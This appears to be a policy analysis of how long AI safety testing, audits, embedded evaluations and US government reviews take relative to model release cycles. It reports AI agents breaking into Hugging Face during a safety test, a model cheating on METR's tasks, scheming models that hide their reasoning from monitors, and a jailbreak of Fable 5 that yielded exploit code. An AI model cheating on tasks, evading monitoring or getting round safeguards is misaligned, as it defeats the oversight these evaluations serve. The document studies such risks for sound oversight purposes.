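The table shows this for three testing periods. The last column gives the chance that the danger exists after testers find nothing, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that they put that chance at 20% before they began.

| Days of testing | Chance of missing a danger that exists | Remaining chance that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 16% |
| 14 | 49% | 11% |
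| 60 | 5% | 1% |

In an invented example, five days of testing that find nothing lower the chance of danger only from 20% to 16%, which should barely reassure anyone. But if the testers find the danger on day two and can reproduce it, they can be nearly certain that it exists, and another two months of testing would change little. Real days of testing aren't equally productive, since known methods may find the obvious dangers in the first week, while an unusual one could take months to find. For example, a two-week test of GPT-4 would have ended well before its testers found some of its concerning capabilities.

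Positive findings can also be wrong. Of the 27 runs that METR's monitor flagged for cheating, 13 were false alarms. A person can find such errors fairly quickly by reading the 27 transcripts, but can't check for an attack that no one has thought of. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a common reasoning flaw that reviewers look for in safety claims.

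Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because a better scaffold might have let it succeed. In 2024, METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than the best public models METR had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. When the US and UK government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 later that year, they described their results as a partial assessment at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and warned against taking them as an indication that the model was safe to release.

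Testers can compensate for a short window with other evidence. METR concluded that further development at OpenAI over the six months after Codex-Max would pose a low risk of AI automating AI research or of models surviving independently of people. It extrapolated the past trend in time horizons to a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and thought that even 20 hours was below the level needed for a catastrophe of either kind. Two weeks of testing could support this conclusion because METR also had several years of data from earlier models, and because its worst case was well below the dangerous level. But the conclusion relied on OpenAI's statements about how it had trained the model, which METR had not independently verified, and assumed there would be no sudden breakthrough.

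More time doesn't always solve the problem. In METR (2026), the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different estimates of the model's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Counting cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An extra month with the same tasks would probably not have helped, because the model would have kept cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on and better suited to measuring very capable models.

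Extra time doesn't help much, either, if a model recognises the test.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are a good guide to situations other than those tested. This may not matter much when testers find a danger, because one realistic situation can be enough to justify a fix. But a finding of safety has to hold in situations nobody tested, including those users create after release.

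### Should testing begin during training?

Some evaluators think that asking for more time just before release misses the more important problem. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a smart model with goals its developer didn't intend would already cause harm during training or internal tests.

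The week before Axios published its article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, so the harm came before any release. Testing just before release can also start months too late if staff already use the model, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how a model could cause harm before release if someone stole it, employees misused it, or it pursued its own goals inside the company. METR's recommendations include testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at least before staff use a model widely. For theft, METR puts more weight on security, because knowing a model is dangerous does little to stop someone from copying it.

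Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, makes a more detailed case for examining training itself in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The paper focuses on scheming, where an AI covertly pursues misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers can't follow its reasoning. Both may be true by the end of training. Earlier in training, the model may still write out its reasoning about how to manipulate the process, because it hasn't yet learned to manipulate it without doing so. A tester who sees only the finished model would miss that evidence.

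Apollo proposes letting outside evaluators test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the data and rewards used in training, or review a log of how the developer responded when something went wrong. The log matters because a developer who keeps correcting suspicious-looking reasoning might teach the model to hide it. Testing the final model adds directly to the time before release, but these three assessments could take place during training, and Apollo doesn't expect them to cause any delay.

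This would remove one of the main reasons for short windows. If a model takes ten weeks to post-train, testers could work for most of that time without asking the developer to postpone anything. Some tests would still have to wait for the final version, but the testers would already have their scaffolds working and know what to look for.

The case depends on scheming being easier to see during training, and Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. A longer forum version of the post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, gives a probability of more than about 50% that scheming would be detectable at some point in post-training but much harder to detect at the end. It cites reports from both OpenAI and Anthropic of models reasoning about how their training would be graded, and says this tendency seems to grow as training goes on. These reports show that relevant reasoning can be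 visible during training, but not that it would disappear from the final model.

Apollo also admits that it is unclear how to test for a scheming model, even with perfect access, because no one has yet seen one emerge in the wild. Access would be difficult to arrange, since training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it plans to carry out these assessments, which is a reason to be careful with its estimate of their value, though the argument doesn't depend on Apollo doing the work.

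Testing during training can't replace testing the finished product, because the developer may still change the model, its filters and the tools it can use. If the danger is that the public will get help with cyberattacks, testers need to attack the version the public will have. METR thinks pre-release testing is probably still necessary for this reason, though it considers such testing insufficient. Testing checkpoints can be both the bad practice that OpenAI's former employee described and part of Apollo's solution, because a checkpoint is weak evidence about the final model's safeguards but may be the best evidence about what happened during training.

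Hobbhahn's argument is therefore strongest for misaligned models and weakest for misuse by customers. Earlier tests also need secure computers, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people trying to contain it.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors in November 2026. The agreements focus at first on models during training and internal use, and Apollo's team will have four months.

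## Do audits and studies finish before the model is replaced?

Testers can often finish examining one model before its developer replaces it, but deeper audits and controlled experiments usually take too long. For example, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days before Anthropic released it, whereas checking how a whole company works takes months. Depending on their subject, some late findings are obsolete once a new model is released, while others are hardly affected.

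### Four levels of assurance

Audits check a company's claims and practices using non-public information. In a January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
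| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, records of decisions, staff across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal safety messages, all relevant staff | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
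| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues consider the costs very uncertain, and they assume significant investment for the last two dates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

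Suppose a developer claims that it tested a model for dangerous abilities and followed its own rules before releasing it. At level 1, an auditor reads the documents, talks to key staff and runs some separate tests. At level 2, the auditor also repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks the release records. At level 3, the auditor watches managers make the release decision and uses computing records to look for training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat and checks the hardware too.

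Greater confidence requires a longer audit. With a release interval of 56 days, a three-week audit at level 1 has a lag ratio of about 0.4, while a six-month audit at level 2 has one of about 3.3. The lag ratio doesn't really apply to levels 3 and 4, because the auditor is there continuously. How quickly the auditor notices a change matters instead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) resembles level 2 in length and access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It also interviewed staff. The report came out on 5 November, 85 days after the work began. Anthropic's median release interval is 48 days, which gives a lag ratio of about 1.8. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus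 5.5 during the assessment, and Fable 5.2 four days after METR published the report.

The report was still reasonably current because METR was measuring the company's pace rather than a single model. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate in Anthropic's own document for a recent model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training finished between July and October. Access to unreleased models can therefore make up for some of the time an audit takes.

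### What a new model makes out of date

Findings about one model become outdated sooner than findings about the company that built it, because a new model doesn't change who is responsible for what. Even connecting the same model to a new tool or relaxing a filter can outdate a finding, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors review governance, security and safety culture once or twice a year, and individual training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the live system continuously. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade after a material change.

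There is no agreed definition of a material change. The choice of which models to compare matters as much as the threshold. If an auditor reopened a certificate only when a model scored at least 5 points higher on Epoch's index than the previous model, a certificate for GPT-5 would have stayed valid through all five releases up to GPT-5.5, despite their combined gain. Comparing each model with the last one audited would take that combined gain into account.

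When models keep improving, an audit's warnings stay relevant longer than its reassurances. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, when Anthropic had already released three more flagship models. The finding of low risk is weak evidence about these newer models, while the warning probably applies to them even more because they are more capable.

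Criticism of a company's methods can still apply after several models have been replaced. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey of model use, which METR thought had too few participants and badly framed questions. The same objection would apply to any later report that relied on a similar survey, whichever model it covered.

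Finally, an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company as soon as it is published. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this error "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. An auditor who examined only Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 could have described that model accurately and still missed Mythos Preview.

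### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

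Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. MS Law Group, which described the bill before the governor signed it, says auditors must check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and whether there are material gaps. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor that sells to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

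If an auditor reports once a year, T is 365 days. The table shows T divided by the release intervals measured for 2025 and 2026. The ratios for 2028 will differ if developers are releasing models faster or slower by then.

| Release interval | Days | Lag ratio of an annual audit |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's flagships | 56 | 6.5 |
| All flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 18 | 20 |
| One developer's whole-number generations | 383 | 0.95 |

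If a model were released at a random point in the audit year, the year would end six months later, on average. By then its developer would have released about three newer flagships. The auditor would still need time to write the report, and the developer could take up to 30 more days to publish it.

A ratio of 6.5 is less of a problem than it appears for the duty Illinois has created, though, because the auditor has to examine whether the company followed its procedures, and each of the year's six or seven releases is a chance to check. Skadden notes that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys each new or substantially modified model, so the auditor can compare those reports with internal records. It is still useful to learn in December that the company skipped a risk assessment in March.

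The greater weakness is that a company can comply with a poor framework. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and the law firms describe audits that check compliance without testing afresh whether each model is dangerous. An annual audit can show that a company has broken its promises, but it will usually come too late to stop a particular release.

### Studies that outlive their models

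Some evidence is slow to produce because people have to do the work in real time. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble part of the process of producing a virus, either with access to AI models or with only ordinary internet sources. The researchers registered their plan in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

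About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Those percentages represent roughly four and five people, too few for the trial to rule out a useful effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

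Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, about eight months after it began. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out before the laboratory work ended. Between the start of the trial and the end of January, OpenAI released three flagship models, Anthropic two and Google one, and the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points. The trial's lag ratio was about 2.8, based on the 2025 median of 87 days between releases.

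The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make beginners competent at this work, but much weaker evidence about 2026 models. Repeating it would take months again, because novices would still need that long to learn to grow cells. The internet group's results don't depend on the model, though. They show how far beginners get without an AI assistant, so a later trial could use them as a rough comparison. Publishing the main result soon after the laboratory work ended would have saved several months.

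Benchmarks stop being useful when models score so high that the remaining differences mean little. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

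The problem set had lasted 14 months, but for much of that time Epoch was using a faulty version. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected set lasted about three months.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, may not challenge AI models for much longer. Humans can solve all of the puzzles, but the best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, but 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models.

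Auditors who depend on such tests need a steady supply of new ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that models' AI R&D capabilities are also getting harder to measure. One response is to set fewer, longer tasks with no maximum score. METR used five such tasks to evaluate Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It had used 170 tasks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Open-ended tasks should stay useful for longer, but five tasks test a narrower range of abilities.

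### Six days inside OpenAI

Findings about a past event remain valid after the developer replaces the model, but they can come too late to influence the next release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and METR published its outside investigation on 26 August, about 44 days later, for a lag ratio of roughly 0.8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after the report.

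The investigators had much less time than those dates suggest. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit at first got two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The three investigators had far more material than they could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs often missed key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were hard to understand. The agents made such a short investigation possible, but partly by replacing human judgement with something worse. A longer stay could have improved the report without delaying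 it, since more than five weeks passed between OpenAI's discovery of its own agents' role and the report's publication.

### Working inside the company

One way to avoid this problem is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who stay inside the company and have access like an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies admit such evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment that day.

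OpenAI gave more detail later in September, saying it would let outside organisations assess models during training, internal use and public deployment, with several assessments running in parallel and some lasting weeks or months (Punto Informatico, *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*). It also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

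Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the hidden text.

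Other outside evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic than METR does. The company is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Apollo Research's team of six will publish two reports.

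*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each staff member and any request for more access. Transluce says this isn't employee-like access, but the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

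Thezvi concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge, and Transluce's own description supports that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

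These arrangements are only partly continuous. Apollo's four months will cover about two release intervals, and Transluce's six weeks will cover less than one. Both are closer in length to audits at the first two assurance levels than to the years required for level 3. METR's placement at Anthropic gives it access closer to level 3's, but a level 3 auditor could examine every system and all training data.

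Embedding can still reduce delay considerably. An evaluator who already has a desk, a computer and working tools doesn't need to negotiate access for each model, and can raise problems during training. The company may then learn of a danger within days, but the public has to wait until the evaluator has written a report and the company has checked it for secrets. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the public will get results only for models that OpenAI releases.

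Even with better access, evaluators still need to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make structured claims that an auditor could check.

Apollo is trying to fix the second problem through its work at OpenAI. According to thezvi, it will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An auditor can at least find evidence against each claim. The claim about past internal use will need rechecking as new models arrive, but a flaw in the monitoring system could matter for several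 generations of models.

### How independent are embedded evaluators?

Evaluators who work inside a company learn more, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

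Money is the easiest part of the problem to fix. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and METR evaluated Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But an unpaid evaluator can still lose access. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may think future work or continued access depends on the result, even when payment doesn't.

METR's record at Anthropic is mildly reassuring about evaluators' freedom to criticise developers. METR publicly criticised the company's February risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it much deeper access in October. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects are also kept separate from the embedded team and can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But one evaluator's experience at one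 company doesn't show that others would feel equally free to criticise, especially where the developer approves each member of the team.

In its November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI development would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also said the assessment was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme.

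McCandlish gives a reasonable argument for withholding details from competitors, but not for withholding them from everyone else outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator with the right to see complete findings could check an evaluator's reasoning without publishing the company's secrets.

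## How quickly can a government review a model?

In June 2026, the US government restricted one frontier model three days after its release. Later that month it asked for a limited launch of another, which reached the public 13 days later. Both episodes were much shorter than the typical 56 days between a developer's flagship releases. The government moved fast because it used existing national security powers and negotiated privately, with no published standards. A bill in Congress would replace this with a compulsory review and a fixed deadline. The European Commission already has formal powers over these models, but must take more steps to use them.

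### Voluntary testing

The main US agency for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

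Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can take place on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST didn't say how long the evaluations took.

CAISI cannot make a company take part or hold back a release. Congress has never passed a law establishing it, so its role depends heavily on the administration in office. In spring 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

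President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, whereas an earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review framework and a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

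The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) offers the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public may get the model later than the partners do. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 September, to partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government would have two months before general release. A developer could also offer a single day of access and stay within the "up to 30 days" wording.

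The order doesn't state what happens if the government hasn't finished after 30 days, or if it finds something alarming. It rules out using the framework to create compulsory licensing or preclearance, but leaves agencies' other legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for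 everyone.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The suspension therefore lasted 18 days if measured to the end of the controls, or 19 if measured to the return of customer access. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June.

Stopping the models took hours, and most of the remaining time went on examining the reason for stopping them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit.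 It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders have had to rely largely on the company's version. If that version is right, officials could have run the comparison with older models before issuing the order. The argument for acting first is that the government can restore access to a hosted model but can't undo an attack made with it.

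The timing also shows a limit of pre-release review. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers in the weeks before launch, and that they spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Three days after release, the US government acted on a technique that someone else had found.

Export controls let the government act quickly and with binding force. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. But the controls suited the problem poorly because they applied to foreign nationals, while anyone could exploit the weakness that caused concern. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a Canadian hospital could have lost access to the model even as American criminals continued to use it.

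The suspension ended when the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after negotiating a set of security commitments with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research.

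### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

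OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June and to the general public on 9 July. It had already been showing the model to officials for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), so the whole process took roughly six weeks. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives.

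Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. More testers can shorten the technical work, but the process will often take longer when more agencies have to agree.

The government made a request and OpenAI complied, so nobody had to identify a legal power. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted it with the binding order Anthropic received. I doubt OpenAI felt entirely free to refuse, because the government had shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. It's unclear who chose the first customers. Axios reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making such a process permanent, saying it keeps good tools from users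 and cyber defenders. OpenAI also loses sales while customers wait.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its review framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

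The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, although the government was already reviewing models. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the week before that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after some form of review, but the public does not know how long the review lasted or what standard the model had to meet.

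### A deadline for the reviewer

The American AI Security Act would make reviews compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, and the House sent it to two committees. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk reports that reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

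The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If a developer submitted a model on 1 March, the deadline would be 31 March, or 30 April with the extension. If the NSA recommended changes on 20 March, the developer would generally have to make them before deploying the model. If the government hadn't completed the required review by the final deadline, the developer would be allowed to deploy.

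This is a review clock, a fixed period with a stated consequence if the reviewer misses the deadline. The executive order sets a number of days but no such consequence.

The table compares the periods in this section with the median release intervals measured earlier, which were 56 days for one developer and 18 days for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together.

| Process | Days | Lag ratio, one developer | Lag ratio, three developers |
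|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 limited launch | 13 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Fable 5 suspension, to the end of the order | 18 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Executive order, longest access period | 30 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| American AI Security Act, with extension | 60 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

When the review comes before release, a ratio above 1 means the developer may have the model's successor ready before the review ends. The model can't become outdated on the market, because it hasn't been released. If the NSA could examine both models at once, a constant 60-day wait would delay each one by up to two months without making releases less frequent.

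The NSA would need enough staff to do that. If it had spent 30 days on each of the 16 flagships released in the first eleven months of 2026, it would have been reviewing between one and two on an average day. At 60 days each, the average would have been nearly three. If those 60-day reviews had come just before the actual release dates, it would have been reviewing four models at once in late August: Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Modified versions and other companies' models would add to the workload.

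Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But setting a deadline in the bill would not by itself give the NSA the capacity to meet it, and the effect of a staff shortage on safety would depend on what happens if the deadline passes before a review is finished.

### Release by default or refusal by default

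If the reviewer misses the deadline, release by default lets the developer go ahead, while refusal by default makes it keep waiting. US drug regulation uses refusal by default, so a company can't sell a new drug just because regulators miss their target date for a decision.

If a model can be released by default once the review deadline passes, officials who miss it lose their chance to ask for changes. They will also look careless if the model then causes harm, so they have good reason to examine the most worrying abilities early. The developer, however, may gain from a slow review. It could answer questions late, hand over a confusing mass of documents, or submit a model when the agency is busiest. Politicians who dislike the review could also weaken it without repealing the law, by cutting the agency's budget.

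Refusal by default gives the developer a reason to answer quickly and to support funding the reviewer well. But it also lets the agency block a model by doing nothing, which is hard to challenge because there is no decision to appeal. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one.

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a deadline passes with the review unfinished. Let p be the chance that the model has a danger that a completed review would have caught, H the harm from releasing it in that case, and D the cost of holding back a harmless model until the review is complete. Release by default has the lower expected cost if:

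pH < (1 − p)D

If a model whose review is unfinished has a 5% chance of being dangerous, release is the better default as long as the harm from releasing a dangerous model is less than 19 times the loss from delaying a safe one. If the chance is 1%, the figure is 99 times. Nobody knows the chance for a real model, but it is probably higher for models with unfinished reviews than for models in general, because reviewers will tend to take longer over a model that looks dangerous.

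H depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers on the evening it received the order, so the government could allow the release of a hosted model at the deadline and still stop it later. Nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them. If the deadline passes without a decision, a law could therefore allow hosted models by default and refuse open weights above some level of danger. That would be harder on open-source developers, who are often less able to afford a delay.

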